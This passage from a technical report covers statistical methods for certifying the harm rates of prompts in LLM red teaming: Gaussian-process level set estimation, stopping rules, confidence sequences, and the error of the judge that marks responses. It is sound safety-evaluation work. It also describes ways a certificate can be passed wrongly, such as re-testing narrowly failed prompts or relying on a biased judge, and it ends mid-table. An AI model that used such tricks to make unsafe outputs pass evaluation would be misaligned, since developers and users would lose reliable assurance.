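The rule is conservative for the engineers' purpose because they want an average failure rate, which a few mistakes among many thousands of conditions barely change. It is too lax for certifying a region, because if 1,000 prompts all only just met it, about 23 would be on the wrong list. *Evaluating Gaussian Process Metamodels and Sequential Designs for Noisy Level Set Estimation* (Lyu, Binois and Ludkovski, 2020) also scores an estimate by the share of the region it misclassifies, which is an easier target than classifying every prompt correctly.

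Another common approach is to stop when the estimate stops changing. *Probabilistic Assessment of Rare Transient Instability Events via Kriging-based Active Learning Framework* (2026) stops when the last few estimates of a failure probability agree to within a tolerance. According to the 2021 survey, such rules often stop too early if the first model is very inaccurate. An estimate can also hold steady only because the tests keep drawing from the same part of the pool.

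### Sampling the F-score

The F1 score from the lake and server experiments would be a natural target, but calculating it requires the true answers, so Qing and colleagues estimate it from the Gaussian process. They are looking for all the engineering designs that meet a specification, but their method applies directly to prompts.

The tester draws a complete set of harm rates for the pool from the posterior distribution and treats it as the truth. The current lists then have a score against that draw:

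F1 = 2 × (prompts on the unsafe list that are unsafe in the draw) / (prompts on the unsafe list + prompts unsafe in the draw)

Repeating this 500 times gives 500 possible scores. Sampling stops when the 5th percentile of these scores has been above a target for five rounds in a row.

In one experiment, researchers looked for designs for a small antenna that would work at the right frequency. The stopping rule ended sampling after 71 iterations, and the researchers then simulated 3,000 random designs to check the result. The model had labelled 372 of them as meeting the specification, but 7 of those did not, and it had missed 18 that did, for an F1 score of 96.7%. All 25 mistakes were near the edge of the region that met the specification.

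That is a good result for an antenna designer, who mostly wants many workable candidates. In red teaming, the 18 missed designs would be unsafe prompts on the safe list. An F1 target also limits mistakes only in proportion to the size of the unsafe set, so it allows more errors for a system with more unsafe prompts. The same is true of the rule in *Bayesian Active Learning of (small) Quantile Sets through Expected Estimator Modification* (2025), which stops when the expected relative error of the estimated set is small enough.

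The F1 score works particularly badly for a very safe system. If the unsafe list is empty, the numerator is zero, so the score is zero for any draw that contains an unsafe prompt and undefined (0/0) for a draw that contains none. If the safe list is scored instead, the result can be misleadingly high. If 10 prompts in a pool of 10,000 are unsafe and the tester misses all of them, the safe list still has an F1 score of 99.95%.

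### Adding up the chances of error

Ishibashi and colleagues set a stricter target in *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion*. Their rule limits the chance that even one point is on the wrong list by more than the margin.

The paper uses δ for the confidence level, whereas δ usually means the error probability, so δ = 0.99 in the paper is δ = 0.01 in this report. The paper's ε is the full width of the band around the threshold, which is twice the margin. The rule below uses this report's notation.

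The margin divides the possible harm rates into three ranges: above h + ε, below h − ε, and the band in between (4% to 6% in the five-prompt example), where either list is acceptable. That leaves two possible mistakes, which are listing a prompt as safe when its rate is above the band and listing it as unsafe when its rate is below. The Gaussian process gives a probability for each one. With Φ standing for the cumulative normal distribution:

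P(f(x) > h + ε) = Φ( (μₜ(x) − h − ε) / σₜ(x) )

P(f(x) < h − ε) = Φ( (h − ε − μₜ(x)) / σₜ(x) )

The tester puts the prompt on whichever list has the smaller chance of a mistake. In practice this means the safe list if the predicted rate is below h and the unsafe list if it is above. The smaller chance is the prompt's score:

r_min(x) = min{ P(f(x) > h + ε), P(f(x) < h − ε) }

Sampling stops when the scores of all the prompts in the pool add up to no more than the error probability:

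Σ r_min(x) ≤ δ

By Theorem 3.1 in the paper, the lists are then accurate to within the margin with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof uses the union bound, as the derivation of LSE's β did. The chance of at least one mistake is at most the sum of the scores, however strongly the mistakes are correlated. This sum is also the expected number of mistakes in the whole pool.

The five-prompt example shows how this differs from LSE. These are the predictions after the tests on C and D:

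| Prompt | Predicted rate (%) | Standard deviation (points) | List | r_min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 1.56 | safe | 0.16% |
| B | 2.4 | 1.56 | safe | 1.02% |
| C | 3.2 | 0.95 | safe | 0.16% |
| D | 8.7 | 0.95 | unsafe | under 0.001% |
| E | 8.4 | 2.64 | unsafe | 4.98% |

The scores add up to 6.3%, so a tester who wants an error probability of at most 5% has to continue. Most of the total comes from E. If 400 tries on E gave a rate of 8%, its score would fall almost to zero and the total to 1.3%, and the tester could stop after three tests. A tester who wants an error probability of at most 1% would still have to continue, because B's score alone is above 1%.

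With the theorem's multipliers, which make its bounds hold in every round, LSE had classified only D after the first two tests. The 2025 rule draws up both lists once, at the end, from the final predictions. The tester can check the sum after every test without any correction for repeated checking. If the model is right, the probability of a mistake given all the results so far is at most δ whenever the rule stops. (Like Theorem 1, this averages over possible functions. Ordinary confidence intervals for one prompt's yes-or-no results do need a correction.)

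Ishibashi and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the F-score from the fact that only points inside the band can be misclassified once the guarantee holds. For example, if the unsafe list has 100 prompts and at most 8 prompts in the pool are inside the band, the F1 score is at least 95.8%.

### How the rules compared in experiments

Ishibashi and colleagues tested their rule at 99% confidence on three test functions, each on a grid of 400 points. They also tested it on measurements of silicon ingots, taken on a 161 by 121 grid (19,481 points). They compared it with F-score sampling and with a rule that stops only when every point is classified.

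The all-classified rule often failed to stop because it could not classify noisy points near the threshold. This version had no margin, so the result doesn't contradict the proof that LSE always finishes. F-score sampling sometimes stopped too early. The new rule generally stopped once further measurements would have helped little.

Like the lake and server data, the ingot data suited all three rules, because neighbouring points on an ingot tend to have similar properties.

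Whether the new rule triggers also depends heavily on how the tester chooses the tests. For 400 points at 99% confidence, the average score has to be at most 0.000025, so one neglected point with a score above 1% is enough to keep the run going. When the researchers combined their stopping rule with other methods of choosing tests, it rarely triggered. A red team that picks prompts by hunch would still get a valid certificate if the rule triggered, but it might run out of money first. One remedy is to let people choose the early prompts and then switch to testing whichever prompt contributes most to the sum of the scores.

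### What the rule demands of a prompt pool

For a pool of 10,000 prompts at 99% confidence, the scores must add up to 0.01 or less, so the average chance of a mistake per prompt can be at most one in a million. A prompt with a score of one in a million has a predicted rate 4.75 standard deviations from the far edge of the band.

If the tester measures each prompt separately, reducing the chance of error from one in a hundred to one in a million takes only about four times as many tries, because the normal distribution falls off so quickly. The total allowed chance of error also doesn't have to be divided equally among the prompts. If 9,500 of them are so clearly safe or unsafe that their scores are practically zero, the other 500 can average a 1 in 50,000 chance of error, which requires about 4.1 standard deviations and a quarter fewer tries than one in a million.

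The model's probabilities must also be accurate this far into the tails, which is a more demanding requirement. Harm rates come from counts of yes-or-no outcomes, which are only roughly normal. Suppose a prompt has a true harm rate of 6% and the tester samples it 400 times. The normal approximation gives a chance of about one in a million of seeing at most one harmful answer, while the exact figure is about one in two billion. The chance of seeing 47 or more harmful answers is about ten times what the approximation gives. A model that is adequate for 95% intervals can therefore be far off for probabilities near one in a million.

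The 99% in such a certificate is therefore less reliable than it appears. A tester could accept a higher error probability, such as 5%, but with 10,000 prompts that only raises the average allowed per prompt to five in a million. Reducing the pool helps more, since the rule doesn't require near-duplicate prompts, but the certificate would then cover fewer prompts.

### When the model is wrong

The tester calculates every score from the fitted model's predictions and standard deviations. If the model is wrong about part of the pool, the sum can fall below δ while unsafe prompts remain on the safe list. Ishibashi and colleagues found that their rule could stop too early when the kernel's length-scale was misestimated. A length-scale that is too long would cause this because it makes the standard deviations of untested prompts too small.

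*Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis* (Yeh, 2026) provides direct evidence of how such a rule can fail. Some of its test problems were structures that could fail in several ways, each corresponding to a separate region of the input space. The stopping rule added up the chances of misclassification, divided by the number of predicted failures, and stopped sampling when the result was at most 2% in two consecutive rounds.

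In all 198 runs where the model failed to learn at least one of the failure regions, it underestimated the probability of failure. The stopping rule accepted 17 of these runs, with estimates between 38% and 89% of the true value. The other 181 reached the simulation limit without satisfying the rule. A tester who saw only the final estimate from one of the 17 accepted runs would have had no warning that it was too low.

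Yeh's rule is much looser than the one from 2025. With 100 predicted failures, it allows 2 expected mistakes, while the 2025 rule allows 0.01 at 99% confidence. A stricter limit might have kept some of the 17 runs going, but it can't solve the problem in general. A model that has missed a region completely may give the points there almost no chance of failing, so they add almost nothing to the sum. The model could miss a cluster of prompts with an unusual jailbreak in the same way if it treats them as similar to harmless ones.

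Requiring the rule to hold for several rounds in a row protects against a brief fluke, such as a bad fit to the first few results. Yeh's rule already required two rounds, so this offers limited protection against a missed region. Qing and colleagues acknowledge that their estimated F1 scores can be too high or too low if the real function doesn't behave like a draw from the Gaussian process. They suggest averaging over different kernel settings or over several kernels, which takes much more computation. Averaging would widen the range of possible harm rates when the kernels disagree, but it wouldn't help if all of them misclassified the same unsafe prompts as harmless.

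Yeh recommends separate checks that the tests have covered the input space. A red team could test a random sample of the safe list after the stopping rule ends the main sampling. If several of these prompts are clearly unsafe, the kernel is wrong and the team should withdraw the certificate. A clean sample is weaker evidence, because if 10 prompts on a safe list of 9,500 are unsafe, a random check of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including any of them.

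### Reporting the unresolved prompts

A stopping rule lets a red team justify when it stopped testing. If the tester and the developer agree on the threshold, margin, error probability and spending limit before testing starts, neither can end the exercise just because the results so far suit them. Anyone with the results and the kernel can also recalculate the sum and check that the run met the agreed target.

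If the testing budget runs out first, the union bound still supports a partial certificate. The tester certifies prompts in order of score, lowest first, stopping before the total exceeds δ, and puts the rest on a third list of unresolved prompts. In the five-prompt example, the scores of A, B, C and D add up to 1.3%, so after only two tests the tester could certify all four at an error probability of 5% and report E as unresolved.

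If the developer needs a firm ceiling of 5%, any prompt on the safe list with a harm rate above 5% counts as a mistake. B's chance of error then rises from 1.0% to 4.7%, and the total for the four prompts rises to 8.6%. The tester would have to leave B unresolved too, which brings the total down to 3.9%.

The unresolved list is more useful if it gives each prompt's predicted rate and standard deviation, because prompts can end up there for different reasons. E has a predicted rate of 8.4%, well above the threshold, but nobody has tested it directly. One more measurement would probably settle it. For a prompt with a true rate of exactly 5%, getting the score down to one in a million from its own results would take about 11,000 tries, even with a margin of 1 point. It is usually cheaper for the developer to treat such a prompt as unsafe and fix the behaviour than to pay for more testing.

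## Measuring a harm rate from yes-or-no outcomes, and what it costs

The examples so far treated a measurement as a rate with a standard error, such as 3% plus or minus one percentage point. But each model call gives only a yes or no from the judge, so the tester has to estimate every rate in a certificate from these outcomes, and estimating low rates requires many calls.

### The cost of a clean record

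The cheapest prompt to certify as safe is one that produces no harmful responses during testing. If its harm rate is p and the tries are independent, the chance of n harmless responses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To place the rate below a threshold h at 95% confidence, the tester needs enough tries that a prompt at the threshold would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

(1 − h)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − h)

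For a threshold of 5%, the right-hand side is 58.4, so the tester needs 59 tries. A threshold of 1% takes 299 tries, and a threshold of 0.1% takes about 3,000. The number of tries is approximately 3/h. Each try has to be a fresh sample from the model. If the system stores its first answer and replays it, the other 58 tries add no information.

A single harmful response raises the number of tries needed from 59 to 93, and two raise it to 124. Even a fairly safe prompt, with a true rate of 1%, has a 45% chance of producing at least one harmful response in 59 tries. The next table shows how many tries a tester who fixes the number in advance needs for an 80% chance of certifying a prompt below 5%.

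| True harm rate | Tries needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 59 |
| 1% | 124 |
| 2% | 234 |
| 3% | about 600 |
| 4% | about 2,700 |
| 4.9% | about 290,000 |

The number of calls needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance between a prompt's harm rate and the threshold. Showing that a prompt with a 4% harm rate is below a 5% threshold takes about 46 times as many calls as it does when none of the calls produces a harmful response.

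### Exact intervals and the problem with peeking

The standard tool for a record with some harmful responses is the Clopper–Pearson interval. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply it to the harm rate of a single prompt. If x of n responses are harmful, the lower end p_L and the upper end p_U of a 95% interval solve

P(x or more harmful responses, if the rate is p_L) = 2.5%

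P(x or fewer harmful responses, if the rate is p_U) = 2.5%

For 3 harmful responses in 100 tries, the interval runs from 0.6% to 8.5%. For prompt C in the five-prompt example, with 12 in 400, it runs from 1.6% to 5.2%, so without the prior, 400 tries would not have shown whether C's harm rate exceeds the threshold. The calculation uses exact binomial probabilities, so the interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is.

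This version divides the 5% error probability between the two ends of the interval, so it takes 72 tries with no harmful responses to bring the upper end below a 5% harm rate. The figure of 59 comes from assigning the whole error probability to the upper end, which is reasonable for a tester who only wants to show that a prompt is safe.

Both versions require the tester to choose n before seeing any results. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) describes peeking at the data to choose the sample size as a well-known form of p-hacking.

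Suppose a prompt has a harm rate of exactly 5% and the tester wants it to pass. The tester certifies the prompt if the first 59 tries produce no harmful responses. Otherwise the tester continues and checks again at 93 tries, allowing one harmful response, then at 124, allowing two, and at 153, allowing three. Each check alone has at most a 5% chance of passing the prompt, but the chance that at least one of the four passes it is 10.6%. If the tester kept testing and checking this way indefinitely, the prompt would eventually pass, because the observed rate keeps fluctuating and at some point falls low enough.

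A red team can do this without intending to cheat, by giving a few more tries to prompts that narrowly failed. The same problem arises with any algorithm that uses the results so far to choose the next prompt, if the tester then computes an ordinary interval for each prompt.

### Confidence sequences

The remedy is an interval that stays valid however often the tester looks. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define a confidence sequence as a series of intervals, one after each observation, that satisfies

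P(the true value lies in every interval, for all t ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − α

A 95% confidence sequence has a 5% chance of ever being wrong, whereas an ordinary 95% interval has that chance at each sample size. A tester using a confidence sequence can therefore stop at any time and for any reason.

*Inference with Sequential Monte-Carlo Computation of p-values* (2024) gives an explicit formula for yes-or-no data, which goes back to the statistician Herbert Robbins in 1970. After s harmful responses in n tries, with C(n, s) for the number of ways to choose s items from n, the interval contains every rate p for which

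C(n, s) pˢ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ > α / (n + 1)

The proof compares two probabilities for the results so far, in the order they came. The first is their probability under the true rate p, which is pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ. The second is their probability averaged over all rates from 0 to 1, which is 1 / [(n + 1) C(n, s)]. The ratio of the second to the first starts at 1, and its expected value after the next result always equals its current value. By Ville's inequality, such a ratio has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The formula with α = 5% excludes a rate exactly when the ratio for that rate has reached 20, so the chance of ever excluding the true rate is at most 5%.

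The next table compares the two approaches for certifying a prompt below 5% at 95% confidence.

| Harmful responses | Tries needed, number fixed in advance | Tries needed, checking after every try |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 158 |
| 1 | 93 | 210 |
| 2 | 124 | 254 |
| 3 | 153 | 295 |

Howard and colleagues have tighter constructions, one of which stays less than twice as wide as an ordinary interval over five orders of magnitude in sample size. Matching the ordinary interval's width can still take up to four times as many calls.

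In return, the tester can stop early on bad prompts. With Robbins's formula, two harmful responses in the first two tries are enough to classify a prompt's harm rate as above 5%, and so are three in the first six. Very unsafe prompts therefore take very few tries to classify, and the tester spends most tries on prompts that are safe or close to the threshold.

Statisticians face a similar problem when they can only estimate a p-value by simulation and need to know whether it is above or below 5%. Ding, Gandy and Hahn (2016), in *A simple method for implementing Monte Carlo tests*, use a confidence sequence, which limits the chance of a wrong decision however long the simulation runs. Their method sets no limit on the number of draws, so it could run forever if the p-value is exactly at the threshold. *Implementing Monte Carlo Tests with P-value Buckets* (2017) fixes this with overlapping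 ranges, such as "below 6%" and "above 4%", and proves that sampling then ends within a limited number of draws. The overlap serves the same purpose as the margin ε in level set estimation. If a prompt with a true harm rate of 5% produced harmful responses in exactly 5% of its tries, Robbins's formula would rule out rates of 4% and below after about 6,600 tries.

*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) applies sequential testing to individual prompts, but for false statements rather than harmful ones. The procedure samples responses until it can decide whether the prompt's error rate is within the limit or above it, and returns "undecided" if the sampling budget runs out first. It needed few samples to reject prompts with error rates far above the limit, but many for prompts near it.

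### A budget for 1,000 prompts

Suppose a tester wants to certify that all 1,000 prompts in a pool have harm rates below 5%, with at most a 5% chance of any mistake in the whole list. Running each prompt 59 times would take 59,000 calls. If none produced a harmful response, the tester would have 95% confidence in each prompt separately, but not in the whole list.

The union bound divides the 5% equally among the prompts, so each gets an error probability of 0.005%. The number of clean tries, n, must satisfy 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.00005, so each prompt needs 194 tries, for 194,000 calls in total.

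Now suppose the tester knows that the pool consists of 50 groups of 20 prompts and that all prompts in a group have the same harm rate. The tester only has to test 50 rates, so each test can have an error probability of 0.1%. That takes 135 clean tries per group, or 6,750 calls.

| | Clean tries each | Total calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate prompts, number fixed in advance | 194 | 194,000 |
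| 50 identical groups, number fixed in advance | 135 | 6,750 |
| 1,000 separate prompts, checking after every try | 305 | 305,000 |
| 50 identical groups, checking after every try | 242 | 12,100 |

With the number fixed in advance, grouping reduces the cost by a factor of about 29. A factor of 20 comes from having fewer rates to measure, and the remaining 1.4 comes from dividing the error probability among fewer of them. For m groups, the total is about

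m × ln(m/δ) / (−ln(1 − h))

The error probability δ appears only inside a logarithm, so greater confidence requires few extra calls. The number of separate rates, however, multiplies the total number of calls. With 500 groups of two prompts, the total would be 90,000 calls, a saving of only about half.

All of the saving in tries comes from correlation between the prompts' harm rates. If the harm rates were unrelated, each prompt would still need 194 clean tries, however the tests were chosen. A Gaussian process can also use partial correlations, so its saving would fall between none and the factor of 29, depending on how closely the harm rates of similar prompts agree.

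These totals are also best cases. If every prompt had a true harm rate of 0.1%, about 176 of the 1,000 would produce at least one harmful response in 194 tries and need more testing.

Estimating the average harm rate takes far fewer calls. If the tester picks a prompt at random from the pool for each call, 59 harmless responses in a row are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the pool's average is below 5%. Certifying every prompt separately takes more than 3,000 times as many calls.

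### Gaussian processes for yes-or-no data

The Gaussian process formulas in the earlier examples assume that each measurement is the true value plus normal noise with a fixed variance. A single response is 0 or 1, and its standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), depends on the harm rate p. At a harm rate of 5%, the standard deviation is 22 percentage points, more than four times the distance from the threshold to zero.

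Averaging over many tries reduces the noise, but the remaining noise still depends on the unknown harm rate. For 100 tries, the standard deviation is 0.3 percentage points at a rate of 0.1%, about 2 points at 4%, and 5 points at 50%. A model that fixes the standard deviation at 2 points gives too little weight to results from very safe prompts and too much to results from very unsafe ones. Estimating the noise from each prompt's own results can be worse. A prompt with no harmful responses in 100 tries has an estimated variance of zero, so the model would treat its rate as exactly 0%, even though the data are compatible with rates up to about 3%.

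Bernoulli level set estimation avoids this by modelling the single outcomes directly. (A Bernoulli variable is one that can only be 0 or 1.) In *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, the Gaussian process describes a hidden score g(x), which can be any number, and the cumulative normal distribution Φ turns the score into a probability:

f(x) = Φ(g(x))

A harm rate of 5% corresponds to a score of −1.645, so the task becomes finding the prompts whose scores are above −1.645. If the model's prediction for a prompt's score has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability that the prompt is below the threshold is

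Φ( (−1.645 − μ) / σ )

For example, a prompt with μ = −2 and σ = 0.5 has a 76% chance of having a harm rate below 5%. Two standard deviations on either side of the mean cover scores from −3 to −1, or harm rates from 0.1% to 16%. The range can't go below zero, and it is lopsided, as it should be for a low rate.

Yes-or-no data make the calculation harder. The posterior distribution is no longer normal, so the tester has to approximate it. Its variance now depends on the outcomes as well as the tested inputs, as it does in the similar classification model that Lyu and colleagues use. The batch version of LSE relies on updating the variances before any results arrive, and with this model it can do so only approximately.

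The method was designed for experiments on human perception, where a person either detects a faint image or doesn't. *Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes* (2025) uses the same set-up to find visual differences too small to see. The earlier paper's main contribution is an exact formula that gives, for any candidate test, the probability that each other input is below the threshold after a "yes" and after a "no". An algorithm can then choose the test that should most improve the classification across the whole space.

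The straddle rule was among the best methods on a problem with two inputs, but on one with eight inputs it did substantially worse than quasi-random search, which spreads the tests evenly and ignores the results. Rules that consider only what a test reveals about its own location also did badly. On a problem with six inputs, one of them placed 99% of its tests near the edges of the space, because noisy single outcomes never reduced the uncertainty there enough to shift the tests elsewhere. Rules that counted a test's effect on the whole space did best. The same pattern appeared in simulations based on 1,000 real responses from a vision experiment.

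Text embeddings have far more than eight dimensions, so a red team that makes one call at a time should not assume that LSE's ambiguity score, a close relative of the straddle rule, will beat picking prompts at random. The paper recommends always including a random or quasi-random baseline, which would require little extra from a red team.

Like the lake and server experiments, these experiments measured average accuracy, not how often a complete list contains a mistake, and the paper proves no bound on how often that happens. A tester could use the method to choose prompts and then apply confidence sequences to each prompt's own results, but that certificate could not use correlations between prompts to reduce the number of samples needed.

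### What a clean result proves

A 95% confidence level doesn't mean that a prompt with a clean record has a 95% chance of being safe. Kaur measures the evidence in a different way, by comparing two possible harm rates, p and a lower rate rp. A clean record of n tries multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

Λ = [ (1 − p) / (1 − rp) ]ⁿ

For a single prompt, the two rates might be 5% and 2.5%. After 59 clean tries, Λ is 0.22, so a tester who began with even odds would still give the higher rate an 18% chance. The confidence level only limits how often a prompt at the threshold would pass. Reducing the odds of the higher rate by a factor of 100 takes 178 clean tries.

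Kaur sets the required factor, τ, by the cost of a mistake. If releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as costly as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start even, then τ should be 1/100. Solving for n gives approximately

n ≥ −ln τ / ( p(1 − r) )

With r at one half and τ at 1/100, the exact formula gives 915 clean trials for a harm rate of 1%, and 92,097 for a rate of 0.01%. Turned around, the formula gives the lowest rate that a fixed budget can address. For 100,000 trials, even halving the odds is impossible for rates below about 1.4 in 100,000:

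p_min ≈ ln 2 / (100,000 × 0.5) ≈ 0.000014

A threshold of 5% is thousands of times higher than this, so budget is the only obstacle there. For the most severe harms, a developer might want a threshold of one in a million, and a clean record of any practical length would then be almost worthless.

The formula uses the number of independent trials, which red teams can easily overcount. An expert who sends 100 probes, each based on the previous reply, has run only one trial by Kaur's count. An algorithm such as LSE also adapts to its results, but it sends fixed prompts and each response is a new draw, so every call is a valid trial for that prompt. For attacks that unfold over a conversation, the tester would have to define the harm rate per conversation and run the whole attack from the start for each trial.

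Benchmarks have a similar problem when many of their prompts come from a few templates. Kaur applies a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between prompts from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, a benchmark of 520 prompts provides about as much evidence as 153 independent ones. Having fewer distinct cases weakens a claim about prompts in general, but it helps with certifying a fixed pool because there is less to check.

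### Lower bounds from the tree of possible outputs

For very low harm rates, Nazeri and colleagues avoid random sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its possible responses to a prompt form a tree, and the probability of each response is the product of the probabilities along its branch. Adding up the probabilities of all the harmful responses would give the exact harm rate, but the tree is too large to explore fully.

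Exploring only part of the tree still gives a lower bound, since the unexplored branches can only add to the total. The bound is certain, with no error probability. The method assumes that a harmful text stays harmful whatever comes after it, so the search can count a whole branch as soon as the judge marks its beginning as harmful.

To find harmful branches quickly, the researchers compare the model's internal activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses and use the direction that separates them to guide the search. If this direction guides the search poorly, the bound is lower than it could be but still correct.

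In one experiment, the researchers asked Microsoft's Phi-4 model for the ingredients of an explosive and allowed each method 1,000 generated tokens. Ordinary sampling found nothing harmful and usually gave a Clopper–Pearson interval of 0 to 26% for the harm rate. The tree search gave lower bounds between zero and about 3 in 100 trillion, depending on the output settings. The highest lower bound in any experiment was about 1.3 in a million, for a question about robbing banks put to a small Llama model.

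These bounds prove that a harmful response is possible, but they are tens of thousands of times too low to show that a prompt's harm rate exceeds 5%. A lower bound also can't show that the rate is below a threshold. In principle, the tree could give an upper bound as well, equal to 1 minus the total probability of the harmless branches. To certify a prompt below 5%, the search would have to find harmless branches totaling more than 95% of the probability. That might be feasible for a model that nearly always gives the same short refusal, but not for long and varied answers.

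The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which an outside tester may not have. Its certainty applies only to harm as measured by the judge, which in the explosives experiments was a search for the names of three acids.

### Errors in the judge

More tries make a measured rate more precise, but they don't make the judge more accurate. If the judge is biased, the interval narrows around the wrong rate.

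A judge that misses half of all harmful responses and raises no false alarms would make a prompt with a true rate of 8% look like one at 4%. With enough tries, the tester would certify it below 5% at any confidence level. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for this by moving the threshold. With TPR and FPR again standing for the judge's rates of correct catches and false alarms, the threshold for the judge's marks is

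h′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × h

For the judge that misses half, a true threshold of 5% becomes 2.5%, and a clean record takes 119 tries instead of 59.

False alarms increase the number of calls more. The judge from the earlier example, which catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones, has a corrected threshold of 7.35%. The original budget of 194 tries per prompt was based on safe prompts getting no flags, but with this judge a perfectly safe prompt has only a 0.3% chance of that. The tester has to distinguish a rate of 3% from one of 7.35%, which takes roughly 650 tries per prompt at the same overall error probability. For 1,000 prompts, the campaign grows from 194,000 calls to about 650,000, even if the model never produces a harmful response.

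The tester also has to find out what TPR and FPR are. Feng and colleagues estimate them from a small set of responses labelled by people, and lower the passing mark to allow for errors in the estimates. At 95% confidence, a measured rate passes if it is below

h′ − 1.645 √( h′(1 − h′)/n + h² TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − h)² FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ )

where n is the number of responses the judge has marked, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless responses in the labelled set. More model calls shrink only the first term under the square root. Suppose the same judge's error rates come from 20 harmful and 80 harmless examples. Even with unlimited calls, the passing mark would be 4.3%, which corresponds to a true harm rate of about 1.5%. No amount of sampling could certify a prompt with a true rate between 1.5% and 5%. With ten times as many labels, the limit would rise to about 3.9%.

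Feng and colleagues designed their test for a system's average failure rate over many prompts. If the judge made errors at the same rate on every prompt, the tester could set aside part of the error probability for the judge once for the whole pool, instead of once per prompt. But the judge's error rates seem to vary between prompts. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench judge missed 16 of the 26 harmful Llama-3 responses, and 14 of those misses came from its trouble with misinformation. A correction based on the whole pool would be far too small for the misinformation prompts and too large for others.

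A judge's settings also affect its errors. Wan and colleagues had one judge score responses from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above as harmful gave a harm rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) reworded the instructions to seven models that classify images and text as safe or unsafe. Across 15 versions with the same meaning, the probability of "unsafe" for a given input had an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30. Averaging the probabilities across versions made them more reliable.

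Weng and colleagues also chose cut-offs that kept false alarms to 5% on one dataset and applied them to another. The average false alarm rate there exceeded 5% for every scoring method they tried. A red team therefore can't safely rely on a judge's published error rates. It has to settle the judge's instructions and cut-off before testing, and label responses from its own pool, with enough examples from each topic to see where the judge makes errors.

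## The smoothness assumption and how prompts break it

A Gaussian process saves model calls only when the result for one prompt is evidence about another. This kind of smoothness is easy to accept for chlorophyll in a lake, where readings taken a metre apart are usually similar. Level set estimation can also apply to prompts, even though they are strings of separate words with nothing in between, but prompts can break the smoothness assumption.

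### What smoothness means for text

The discreteness of prompts does not by itself prevent level set estimation. The algorithm in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* assumes a finite set of inputs, and its formulas use only the covariances between the listed prompts, so they don't require any inputs between those prompts. The algorithm takes its formula for β from *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, in which Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) note that kernels also exist for graphs, sets and lists.

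The method assumes that prompts the kernel treats as similar have similar harm rates. Whether f is smooth therefore depends on both the harm rates and the kernel. A tester who already knew every harm rate could arrange the prompts along a line by harm rate, and f would be smooth along that line. The hard part is finding a kernel that places prompts with similar harm rates close together before testing starts.

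The guarantee has two versions, which state the smoothness assumption differently. Theorem 1 assumes that f is a random draw from the tester's Gaussian process. Two highly correlated prompts could still have very different harm rates, but such draws are rare enough that the error probability δ accounts for them.

The fixed-function version instead requires the norm of f under the kernel to be at most B. According to *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (2017), a bounded norm "effectively enforces smoothness". For a finite pool, the norm has a simple formula:

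‖f‖² = (f − m)ᵀ K⁻¹ (f − m)

Here f − m lists how far each prompt's harm rate is from its prior mean, and K is the table of covariances for the whole pool. The norm is large when prompts with a high correlation have very different rates. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give the multiplier that researchers most often use with this version:

√βₜ = B + R √( 2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + log(1/δ)) )

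R limits how widely the noise can vary. If the kernel matrix K has an inverse, any set of harm rates on a finite pool has a finite norm, so this version of the guarantee covers every possible AI system. But the tester has to supply B, the bound on that norm, and nobody knows its value.

Engineers have run into the same difficulty with SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes machines such as robots while avoiding settings that might damage them. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that there is currently no way to derive an upper limit on the norm from typical engineering knowledge, and that invalid limits lead to significant safety violations. *PACSBO* (2024) explains that a limit that is too high makes the algorithm overcautious, while one that is too low can make it unsafe. As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every implementation of SafeOpt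 and its variants has used a rule of thumb for the multiplier instead, which voids the guarantee.

Estimating the norm from data is possible in principle, but *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) finds only a few attempts, and cites earlier work showing that the fitted function has a lower norm than the true one. A red team is probably in a worse position than a robotics engineer, who can draw on some knowledge of physics.

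### What the assumption saves

The information gain, γ, shows how much a tester gains from correlation. In its formula, ½ log det(I + σ⁻²K), K covers only the measured prompts. Suppose the harm rates are unrelated and each has prior variance s². Then K has s² on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, and the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries. One measurement on each of T different prompts gives

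γ_T = (T/2) log(1 + s²/σ²)

Every new prompt adds the same amount, so one pass through the pool gives a γ proportional to the size of the pool. Putting this into Theorem 1's condition, with s equal to 1 as the theorem's scaling requires, makes T cancel out:

ε² ≥ β_T

When harm rates are unrelated, the theorem does not guarantee that LSE will finish during the first pass unless the margin is at least √β prior standard deviations. With a margin that wide, LSE could have classified every prompt before running any tests, so the theorem does not guarantee any saving.

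The next table gives γ for 1,000 measurements on a pool of 1,000 prompts, with a prior standard deviation of 3 percentage points and noise of 2 points.

| How the harm rates are related | γ after 1,000 measurements |
|---|---|
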